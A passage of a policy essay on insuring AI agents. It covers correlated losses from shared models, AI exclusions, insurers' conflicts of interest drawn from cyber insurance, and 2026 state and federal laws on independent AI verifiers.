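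The direction of the subsidy is easy to believe because this is ordinary adverse selection, but the dollar amounts are much less reliable. The researchers' own rules produced both the losses and the trace-based prices, so the two were likely to match. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 labels they reviewed without changes, but that does not show that the dollar amounts are right. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the trace score only modestly predicted which ones would fail. If one failed task were compared with one successful task, the failed one would have the higher risk score about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Xu and colleagues say their results are evidence about how to design a market, not final prices.

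Traces avoid some weaknesses of tests because they come from real work, where there is no test for the agent to recognise. But a new agent has no history, and a short history is unlikely to include a rare disaster. Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, because otherwise the insurer has nothing comparable to learn from. An agent that only books viewings could build up a useful record quickly, unlike a general assistant that might do any task for any user.

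Because an accurate price doesn't prevent losses by itself, the researchers also used the traces to decide when someone should review an action before the agent carried it out. On the 1,000 real coding tasks, this cut the average of the worst 5 per cent of modelled losses by 72 per cent, and only 19 per cent of tasks needed a review. Traces might be more useful to insurers for preventing losses than for pricing them.

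### When one fault causes every claim

An insurer's claims usually become more predictable as it adds customers. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 a year, costing $1 million in total, and the chance of more than 20 in a year is less than 1 in 500.

Now suppose all 1,000 businesses depend on the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that affects every one of them. The expected cost is still $1 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other.

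The insurer has to keep money available for that year, and investors want a return on it. If they want 8 per cent, the two cases lead to very different prices, even before the insurer adds its other costs.

| | Independent claims | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per customer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Money held above the expected loss | $1 million | $99 million |
| Yearly cost of holding it, per customer | $80 | $7,920 |
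| Price before other costs | $1,080 | $8,920 |

Real insurers can use the same reserves to support other kinds of policy, which would narrow the gap. But selling more policies on the same model would not. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

where

- q is the chance of the shared fault,
- S is the average loss per customer if it happens, and
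- I is the average loss per customer if it doesn't.

In the example, q is 0.01, S is $100,000 and I is zero, so the standard deviation is about $9,950 per customer, whether the insurer has 1,000 customers or a million. If claims were independent, it would be about $315 for 1,000 customers and $10 for a million.

Testing each customer's agent does not solve this problem. If 1,000 agents use the same model and pass the same tests, they could all have a fault that the tests missed, so the insurer has much less evidence than it would from 1,000 independent results. But shared faults make testing the model itself more worthwhile. A test with a 40 per cent chance of finding the fault in time would save an insurer $400 a year on average if it covered one of these customers, and $400,000 if it covered all of them.

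#### Whether using several providers helps

If the 1,000 businesses were spread evenly over three unrelated models, each with a 1 per cent chance of a fault, the insurer would face about a 3 per cent chance of 333 claims instead of a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. Trout and colleagues are somewhat reassured that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps if a model stops working, but it helps less if the model keeps giving wrong answers without anyone noticing.

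A study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen gives another reason for doubt. The university's notice *AI Resilience* (23 November 2026) says that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the systems may share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. For instance, two property agents from rival companies might rely on the same outdated list of rents.

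If so, an insurer that counts how many customers use each provider will underestimate how many could claim at once. *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (finews, 2026) reports that the study also explains why such risks are becoming harder for insurers to price. Zurich has a commercial interest in the subject but would gain little from making its own business look harder than it is.

### The criteria for an insurable risk

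In 1982 the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five are about measuring and spreading losses, two about whether customers can get enough cover at an acceptable price, and two about law and public policy. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied the criteria to generative AI.

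CSIS reports that generative AI failed three of the criteria, but gives two different lists of them. Its opening judgments list the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and information asymmetry, meaning that customers know more about their risks than insurers do. Its later discussion replaces the frequency of losses with the average size of a loss. The later list is right, because the Geneva Association's own summary singles out the same three criteria and, according to its full report, losses should become frequent enough to study in the medium term.

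Testing helps most with information asymmetry, since an insurer that has tested an agent no longer has to rely on the customer's account of how it behaves. It is less useful for estimating the average loss, which depends on what courts award and how many people a mistake affects. The maximum loss depends largely on how many policyholders share a fault, which an insurer can't find out by testing one customer's agent.

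The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. The ratings also cover generative AI as a whole, so a narrow voice agent with a low policy limit could be much easier to insure than they suggest.

### Silent coverage, exclusions and low limits

Most insurers have not put a price on AI risk. In March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in silent coverage, according to Trout and colleagues. In a survey of the Lloyd's market, nearly half of underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses told Deloitte they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

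Customers may be overconfident too. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses, more than 60 per cent of medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing policies covered generative AI. Many may have that cover now but lose it when they renew.

#### The exclusions of 2026

ISO's standard exclusion of generative AI from general liability policies became available on 1 January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and state regulators have approved most such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed excluding "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the property firm could lose its cover if a caller alleged that an AI had misquoted the rent, even if an employee had made the mistake.

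Insurers do not always add an approved exclusion to their policies. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. The filings therefore show which risks insurers want the option to exclude, but they do not show how many customers have already lost cover.

CSIS also reproduces a table that matches 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and marks about 80 per cent of the combinations as excluded. It presents the table as showing insurers' retreat from AI, but the Geneva Association adapted the table from a 2023 publication by the insurance broker Aon, so it predates the 2026 exclusions. Many of the gaps also have little to do with AI, since an employment policy would not normally cover a patent dispute.

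#### What customers can still buy

Some insurers cover AI losses under existing policies but cap the payout. A $10 million cyber policy, for example, might pay no more than $500,000 for losses that involve AI. Others offer explicit AI cover. The insurer CFC added it to seven product lines in June 2026, and specialist policies now have maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million. In October, Snape (2026) reported in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that dedicated AI policies were becoming more common, although much of the risk still spanned older types of policy.

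The low limits make sense for insurers that cannot tell how large a correlated loss might be. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide for the insurer's business customers, warns that AI increases "severity, correlation and uncertainty", partly because customers depend on chains of suppliers.

Trout and colleagues go further and advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. This protects the insurer from having 1,000 customers claim at once, but it leaves those customers with the loss. They may recover little from the supplier, because model developers typically limit what they owe a business customer to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, according to CSIS.

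## Conflicts of interest when the insurer pays

An insurer that excludes AI losses protects its own money without making any AI system safer. Its interests can differ from the public's in other ways too, and the best evidence comes from cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that the government hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and reward customers for adopting them, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to make computer systems more secure.

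### How cyber insurers judge their customers

Most cyber insurers send applicants a long questionnaire. A company may say that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, without realising that some old accounts still don't have it, and an attacker needs only one of those accounts. Such answers are a poor guide to risk, which is another reason most cyber insurers price by revenue and industry and often don't reward better security.

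Low premiums help explain why insurers don't look more closely. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the coverage limit, so a $5 million policy brings in between $2,500 and $25,000 a year. A $10,000 expert assessment would cost more than the whole premium on the cheaper policies.

A surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have similar trouble, partly because experts agree even less about which AI safeguards work than about which cybersecurity safeguards do.

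### When a lawyer is cheaper than a repair

Avraham and Porat point out that an insurer can save money by helping its customer avoid paying victims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault in an AI agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and that victims would have an 80 per cent chance of winning in court. The insurer expects to pay $16,000 a year. It could spend $15,000 a year on a safeguard that removes the danger, or $5,000 on legal advice that cuts the victims' chance of winning to 30 per cent.

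| | Cost | Fall in expected claims | Insurer's gain | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | $15,000 | $16,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Legal advice | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | None |

The insurer does better buying the legal advice than the safeguard. Once it has paid for the advice, the safeguard would save it only another $6,000, so it has no reason to buy both.

Trout calls this the most severe way regulation by insurers can fail, and cites research by Shauhin Talesh on the policies that employers buy against discrimination claims. Talesh found that the insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on treating staff fairly.

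Trout proposes strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove negligence. In the example, if victims always won, the insurer would expect to pay $20,000 a year. Legal advice would not help, and the safeguard would save $5,000 more than it cost. In real cases, lawyers could still argue over who caused the harm and how much it was worth, but they would have less to contest.

### Reports that nobody writes

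After a cyberattack, a company usually needs outside investigators to find out how the attackers got in. Many insurers' emergency hotlines connect directly to a law firm, which then hires the investigators. In American courts, privilege lets companies keep their lawyers' advice secret, and sometimes also the work of experts who help those lawyers.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

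The lawyers became more cautious after 2020, when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing it over a data breach. One lawyer asked for written reports about three-quarters of the time before the ruling and at most a quarter of the time afterwards. Lawyers especially disliked written recommendations. If a company makes only three of nine recommended improvements, its failure to make one of the other six may explain the next attack and help prove that it was negligent.

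This secrecy also affects the insurers. They almost never receive anything in writing from the investigators, and usually get only a phone call in which the lawyers answer factual questions. Some lawyers show insurers slides but won't let them take photographs. Underwriters complained that what they heard was often too vague or inaccurate to improve their pricing.

Insurers mostly put up with this because they also pay for any lawsuit that follows, so a damaging report could cost them money. They worry that they would lose customers if they asked for more. Some lack the expertise to use the reports anyway. One insurer said, "Every carrier is dying for data, they just don't know what data they need."

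Malpractice insurers' files helped anaesthetists discover why patients were dying, but a cyber insurer's files may not even show which safeguards the victim had in place. The few written reports on cyberattacks are a biased sample, because lawyers are more willing to allow a report when the company had good security or the attack harmed nobody else.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, but investigators said it often got garbled on its way to the technical staff, who then had nothing to refer back to a year later. A related paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), cites official US guidance that calls learning and improving one of the most important parts of responding to an incident.

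The legal pressure continues. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* warns that American courts have steadily narrowed the protection for investigators' reports, and that an Australian court ruled similarly in 2025. An AI developer whose agent sends money to the wrong account could therefore follow the same legal advice and fix the fault without writing down the cause. Its insurer would pay the claim without learning whether a better test would have caught the problem.

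### Test findings and refused claims

A customer may also hide faults from its insurer because the insurer could use them to raise the price or refuse a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an Illinois court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the company had overstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication. The company soon agreed to give up the policy.

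Travelers had good reason to object if the answers were false. But customers also learn from cases like this that anything they tell an insurer may matter later. Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they toned down security assessments done before any attack. One had received a terrible assessment and asked the assessors to leave it as a draft. Most interviewees still thought the benefits of testing outweighed the legal risk, so the fear of a bad result probably distorts more tests than it prevents.

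One insurer tried to avoid the problem by waiting until it had paid customers' claims before holding discussions with them. Customers and their lawyers often still withheld information, and the insurer sometimes then declined to renew the policy, which was unlikely to encourage other customers to be frank.

Insurers can fairly reply that they do not refuse most claims. The Geneva Association (2026) cites a global study in which 92 per cent of the potential losses that customers reported fell within their cyber cover. This suggests that customers overestimate the risk of refusal, though it does not show that insurers paid all of these losses in full.

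An insurer that tests an AI agent itself also cannot easily argue later that the developer misled it about a fault its testers missed, for example when they tried the agent's payment tools. This is an advantage of adversarial testing over questionnaires, provided that the developer gave the testers the same version it sells.

### Excluding a danger instead of reducing it

In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russia, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers. Several refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024.

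By then insurers were rewriting their policies. Lloyd's of London told its members that, from 2023, their standalone cyber policies must exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. The exclusions made insurers' losses more predictable without making a company like Merck harder to attack. CSIS describes the spread of AI exclusions as "regulating by withdrawal".

An exclusion can sometimes improve safety, though, because it leaves the loss with the customer, who then has more reason to prevent it. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Trout notes that insurers excluded the resulting losses and also pressed customers to fix their systems. Aviation insurers, for example, would restore cover for airlines that could show they had dealt with the problem.

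This worked because airlines needed insurance to fly and could earn back the cover they had lost. An AI developer whose customers demand proof of insurance is in a similar position if it can pass a test and buy a separate AI policy. If the harm falls on outsiders and nobody demands insurance, an exclusion may leave victims uncompensated because the developer cannot pay.

### Competitors and captives

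Insurers can impose conditions more easily in a hard market, when cover is scarce and expensive and customers therefore have few alternatives. In a soft market, insurers cut prices to compete, and a demanding test may send customers to a rival.

After the surge in ransomware, cyber insurers came to agree on requiring safeguards such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. In 2022 an underwriter told Schwarcz and colleagues about new policy wording that would require customers to hand over every investigator's report, though the insurer was not yet pressing customers to accept it. Trout reports that premiums have since fallen back to roughly their pre-pandemic level. An insurer that insisted on such wording now would therefore probably risk losing more customers than in 2022.

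The agreement on multi-factor authentication shows that competition does not always lower requirements. If all the main insurers require the same safeguard, a customer cannot avoid it by switching between them. The requirement was also fairly cheap to meet and easy to explain. Insurers may find it much harder to agree on how many simulated attacks an AI agent should withstand.

A large developer can avoid outside insurers by using a captive, an insurer that it owns. In theory, the captive has good incentives because its parent bears the whole loss. But it is also likely to share the parent's optimism about its own products. Trout expects a captive to accept more risk if its parent wants to, even if a credit-rating agency downgrades the captive for doing so. If the captive buys reinsurance instead of keeping all the risk, an outside insurer has money at stake and may insist on tests.

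### Whether cyber insurance has reduced breaches

Trout thinks the critics underrate how much cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems throughout the year instead of relying on an annual questionnaire. If a scan finds that a company has left a remote-access program open to the internet, the insurer can warn it before an attacker notices. Insurers also get information from the cloud companies that host their customers' systems. Trout sees repeated adversarial testing as the AI equivalent of this monitoring.

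Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* similarly credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Multi-factor authentication stops many attacks that rely on stolen passwords, so if insurers did speed up its adoption, they probably prevented some breaches. But software companies and regulators were also promoting it, and wider adoption alone doesn't show that breaches fell.

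Trout also points to loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. The ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4 per cent in 2017, the year of NotPetya. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and later fell again. These figures support Trout's argument that insurers price cyber risk fairly well overall.

An insurer's loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, can fall without customers becoming safer. Suppose 100 customers each pay $10,000 and their claims total $700,000, a loss ratio of 70 per cent. If the insurer doubles its prices and the customers suffer the same attacks, the ratio falls to 35 per cent. New exclusions would also lower the ratio, and Trout acknowledges that exclusions are part of why cyber insurance is profitable.

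The most direct evidence comes from *MythBusters*, a study by the insurance broker Marsh and the University of St. Gallen. It used more than a decade of records from Marsh clients with revenues under $1 billion. The researchers grouped companies whose risk had followed similar trends, then compared those that bought cyber insurance with those that did not.

One study found no evidence that insurance attracts ransomware gangs, who might expect an insured victim to pay. But it did not report a fall in attacks on insurance buyers either. If insurers' requirements had greatly reduced the number of successful attacks on their customers, the study should have detected the reduction.

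The study could have missed a modest improvement, and it did not measure how much damage each attack caused. Insured companies may be more likely to tell their broker about an attack, which would hide some of the benefit. Marsh sells cyber insurance, so it had a commercial interest in the reassuring half of the result, but no reason to hide a reduction in attacks.

Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2025* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that companies with separate cyber policies suffer fewer breaches and respond to them quickly. But insurers turn away some companies with poor security, and careful companies may be more inclined to buy cover, so the insured group could have fewer breaches even if the insurance had no effect.

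Cyber insurers plausibly spread particular safeguards, and there is decent evidence that they learned to price the risk. Neither claim is based on measurements showing that insurers reduced breaches. Critics have not proved that insurers had no effect, but the difficulty of finding one after twenty years is some reason to doubt it.

### One company in several roles

AIUC has a further conflict because it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers this combination of roles AIUC's most important weakness and compares it to borrowers paying for their own credit ratings.

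Zeltser is also concerned that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the developer decides which product to certify and which tools and data to include. A property firm might certify an agent that answers questions about flats but leave out the tool the agent uses to take deposits. Zeltser's other concern is that AIUC accredits its own auditors. By contrast, accredited certification bodies assess companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the American accountants' professional body governs SOC 2, a common security report.

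AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. But the insurers behind its policies appear to carry most or all of the risk, so AIUC's own exposure depends on its contracts with them.

A firm that arranges insurance for others typically earns a commission on each premium. In an invented example, a faulty AI agent brings in a premium of $200,000 and leads to an average of $250,000 in claims. With a 20 per cent commission, the firm that approves the agent earns $40,000, while the insurers lose $90,000 before their other costs. If the firm also had to pay 10 per cent of the claims, it would still make $15,000, but at 20 per cent it would lose $10,000. A modest share of the losses could therefore change the firm's decision, provided it exceeds the commission.

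AIUC's main safeguards are its public standard, its outside auditors, its quarterly tests and the insurers' power to stop working with it if claims are too high. That power is probably the strongest check, but it may take years to work, because a harmful fault might not produce a claim until long after AIUC has certified many similar agents.

Combining the roles has benefits too. A company that sees both test results and claims can quickly add a new kind of failure to its standard, whereas separate organisations might argue for months over who should share which data. The combination would be easier to trust if outsiders could repeat AIUC's tests.

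### Hartford Steam Boiler

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now a Munich Re subsidiary called HSB, combined similar roles much earlier. Engineers and businessmen founded it in Connecticut in 1866, when boilers were exploding in factories and on steamboats. It inspected its customers' boilers, published specifications for building them, and paid for the losses itself when they exploded. It reportedly spent more on inspections than on claims for much of its history.

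The boiler insurer's interests were unusually close to the public's. A boiler explosion is hard to hide, and the basic policy covered damage to the customer's own property whether or not anyone had been negligent, so the company could save little by fighting claims in court. Its inspectors could also climb inside a boiler and see the corrosion, and the boiler, unlike many AI agents, would be much the same a month later.

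The explosion record supports the company's reputation less well than one might expect. At least 10,000 boilers exploded in North America between 1870 and 1910, and by the end of that period the yearly total had passed 1,000. This does not prove that the inspections failed, because industry was installing many more boilers and many owners had no insurance. A fairer test would compare insured and uninsured boilers of the same age and design, though careful owners were probably more likely to insure, which could still skew the results.

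In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The cause was a crack hidden where two metal plates overlapped, which an ordinary inspection could easily have missed. Massachusetts introduced strict rules for boilers in 1907. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a model code in 1915, and states gradually made it law.

Explosions became much rarer over the following decades. Better designs and materials helped, and the laws also applied to owners who would never have bought insurance. Insurers' engineers contributed to the code, and many states let insurers' inspectors do the inspections the law requires. So insurers deserve some credit, but the largest improvement seems to have come after governments made good practice compulsory.

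### Remedies for each conflict

No single reform deals with all of these problems. The table lists a remedy for each problem, along with the remedy's main drawback. Some of the remedies come from the scholars above, and others follow from the cases.

| Conflict | Possible remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting claims is cheaper than preventing harm | Strict liability for clearly defined kinds of harm | Needs new law and may raise premiums |
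| The insurer excludes a danger | Restore the cover for customers that pass a specific test | Works only if customers need the cover |
| Competitors drop their tests | A minimum test that all the main insurers require | The minimum may be too low |
| Test findings help the insurer refuse a claim | A promise to pay for faults that the customer disclosed before the policy began | The insurer may charge more or exclude those faults |
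| Nobody writes down what went wrong | Protect the investigation, but require the company to disclose basic facts | Needs new law |
| A customer switches to avoid a repair | Require customers to show a new insurer their last test report | Customers may test less |
| A captive shares its parent's optimism | An outside tester, or a reinsurer that takes part of the risk | Outsiders may depend on the parent for information |
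| One company writes the standard, tests and arranges the cover | Outside accreditation, repeat tests and a share of the losses | Higher costs and slower updates |

Mandatory disclosure, the remedy for missing reports, has the most support. Schwarcz and colleagues would stop plaintiffs from using a company's investigation of an attack, or the improvements it made afterwards, as evidence against it. In return, the company would have to publish standard technical facts about the attack, which victims and regulators could use. Trout also wants disclosure laws, as do Schwarcz and Wolff, who agree with Trout on little else about insurance. They all see that insurers have failed to collect this information on their own.

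Contracts can achieve some of this without a new law. Companies that take card payments have to let a certified investigator examine a breach of card data, and the report goes to the card industry. When hackers stole card details from the retailer Target in 2013, Target had to allow this investigation, though it also ran a separate, confidential one for its lawyers. The card companies could insist because few shops can do without card payments, but a single AI insurer has much less power over its customers.

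Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should encourage or require a structured report on the cause of a loss before they settle a major claim. There is a little evidence that this can work. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of a foreign insurer that refused to pay a cyber claim until it saw the investigators' report, and the customer handed it over. But this demand would give customers another reason to fear that the insurer is looking for an excuse not to pay. Customers would be more likely to report honestly if the policy also let the insurer refuse claims only for fraud or deliberate concealment.

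A minimum test shared by all insurers could also create a conflict of interest. Trout warns that courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that dominated the market could therefore keep claims down by helping every customer meet the usual standard while resisting attempts to raise it. Insurers acting together could have the same interest, so someone who does not pay the claims should be able to make the test harder.

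## Laws on licensed AI verifiers, and the case for compulsory insurance

So far, American legislators have given the job of checking AI developers to private verifiers and auditors, not to insurers. In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs), and Illinois required frontier developers to hire outside auditors. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO. All of these measures let the company choose and pay its own checker, an arrangement Weil objects to.

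### The idea behind the laws

People who write laws on frontier AI know less about it than the companies that build it, and a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets" to address both problems. A government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, and developers would have to buy oversight from one. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues for a similar system, "private governance", and compares it to bank supervision. According to Weil, the non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into a model bill.

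Suppose a state requires that no model give real help to someone making a biological weapon. One IVO might pay biologists to question each model for weeks, while another might use automated tests that cost a tenth as much. Developers will switch to the cheaper IVO if its tests catch as many dangerous answers, and everyone gains, but they would also switch if its tests were merely easier to pass.

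To tell the difference, the state needs to find out which approved models were dangerous. It could do that for frequent failures, such as false answers to customers. But it would have almost no cases to compare for disasters that happen once in several decades, so competition between IVOs is hardest to supervise for the most harmful failures.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI verification on 9 September 2026. Fathom sponsored the better known of them, SB 813, and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much the bill changed:

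1. At first, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have given the developer a defence against liability.
2. Legislators replaced that defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. Injured people could still win, but only by proving that it had not.
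3. They then dropped the presumption and planned a new state commission. By June 2026 it was to write one set of standards for meeting existing state law and another for going well beyond it.
4. The enacted version drops the commission as well. An existing department, the Government Operations Agency, will designate the IVOs, and no developer has to use one.

California's SB 813 was still alive in late July, when Weil wrote that it had failed, but it no longer included the shield from lawsuits it had offered certified developers. CSIS also described the bill as offering a safe harbour from liability. Under the enacted law, the fact that a developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a court can weigh it with the other evidence. Weil's warning that a shield makes an easy pass more valuable therefore has much less force in California now.

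The objection to developers paying for verification still applies, because an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses. The fee must be at reasonable market rates and cannot depend on the result. The IVO must also stay free of that company's control and report relevant changes in its funding sources to the state each year. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating IVOs, so the first ones may be more than a year away.

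In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, State Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls his bill, SB 813, the first such law in the nation. Connecticut's governor had signed a law on IVOs three months earlier.

The second law regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must join a public register from 2029. Auditors may not have a financial or business interest that would be likely to bias them, though they may charge a reasonable fee. They must tell the client about any gaps in the evidence or access they received. Accountants who follow their own profession's rules are exempt from several of these requirements.

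Registered auditors also may not evaluate their own work. This rule probably doesn't apply to AIUC's certificate, because the law covers only audits of compliance with state law and AIUC-1 is a private standard. If it did apply, it would be awkward for AIUC, whose staff help developers add missing safeguards before AIUC tests the result.

The final law weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after signing a favourable report. The law still has a 12-month rule that bars a client's former employees from auditing work they were responsible for.

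### Connecticut, Illinois, Virginia and Ohio

Connecticut's law lets the state's consumer-protection department license up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a voluntary pilot that begins on 1 July 2027. The state sets the outcomes, and the IVOs write the technical criteria and check particular uses of AI against them. CSIS reports that a verified system gains "defined evidentiary weight" in a lawsuit, and that IVO staff may not work for the companies they verify or own shares in them. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

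Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers to have an outside audit every year. But according to CSIS, Illinois does not license the auditors, set standards for their independence or attach any legal consequence to what they find. CSIS makes the same criticism of New York's audit requirement, and worries that developers will pick friendly reviewers and file the paperwork. Virginia has so far only directed a state commission to study the IVO model, through HB 797.

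An Ohio bill, HB 628, offers developers the strongest legal reward for verification, though it was still in committee in early August. Once an IVO had verified a system, courts would presume that the developer was not liable for the kinds of harm the IVO had checked. An injured person could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed intentional misconduct, misled the IVO or hidden a serious risk it discovered later. CSIS regards the bill as the model for a mature IVO law.

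### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would add duties as those companies grow.

A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check every year whether it was following that framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were good enough.

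Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. An IVO might therefore have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a devastating cyberattack, with no reliable figure for either. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, and a developer free to hire either would probably prefer the more optimistic one, as banks did with rating agencies.

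#### What keeps the IVO strict

The developer chooses and pays the IVO, but several of the bill's rules would make leniency riskier than it was for the rating agencies.

- The IVO sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first.
- An IVO that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.
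- The government can order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that nothing requires the government to make a regular practice of it.
- An IVO loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable repair that the developer failed to make.

However, the bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost $1 billion because of a careless assessment could recover nothing from the IVO.

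In a statement welcoming the bill, Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, calls for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, an IVO is accountable almost entirely through the threat to its licence. There is a case for the immunity, because a small firm could never pay for a catastrophe and might refuse the work if it could be sued for one. But the immunity also removes the financial stake that Weil thinks makes a checker careful.

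#### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. OpenAI's head of global affairs has spoken in favour of parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

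The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. Connecticut's pilot and California's SB 813 would probably survive, because they don't require developers to do anything.

### The measures compared

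| Measure | Must developers use a verifier? | Who chooses and pays? | Main independence rules | Effect of a pass in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Usually the company | Fee cannot depend on the result; no control by the company | Court may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Usually the company | No biasing interests; no auditing of one's own work | None specified |
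| Connecticut's pilot | No | Usually the company | No shares in the company or jobs with it | Counts as evidence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, frontier developers | The developer | None | None |
| Virginia HB 797 | No, it only orders a study | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act, rules on IVOs | Yes, very large developers | The developer | Federal licence; IVO must disclose its funding | No protection for the developer |

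Neither California law mentions insurance, and neither does the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act. CSIS and Weil both want to link verification with insurance, but they report no such link in the other states' measures.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

A verifier's independence is of little use if the developer decides what the verifier sees. Brundage and colleagues, writing for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, set out four levels of assurance that are useful for comparing the rules on access.

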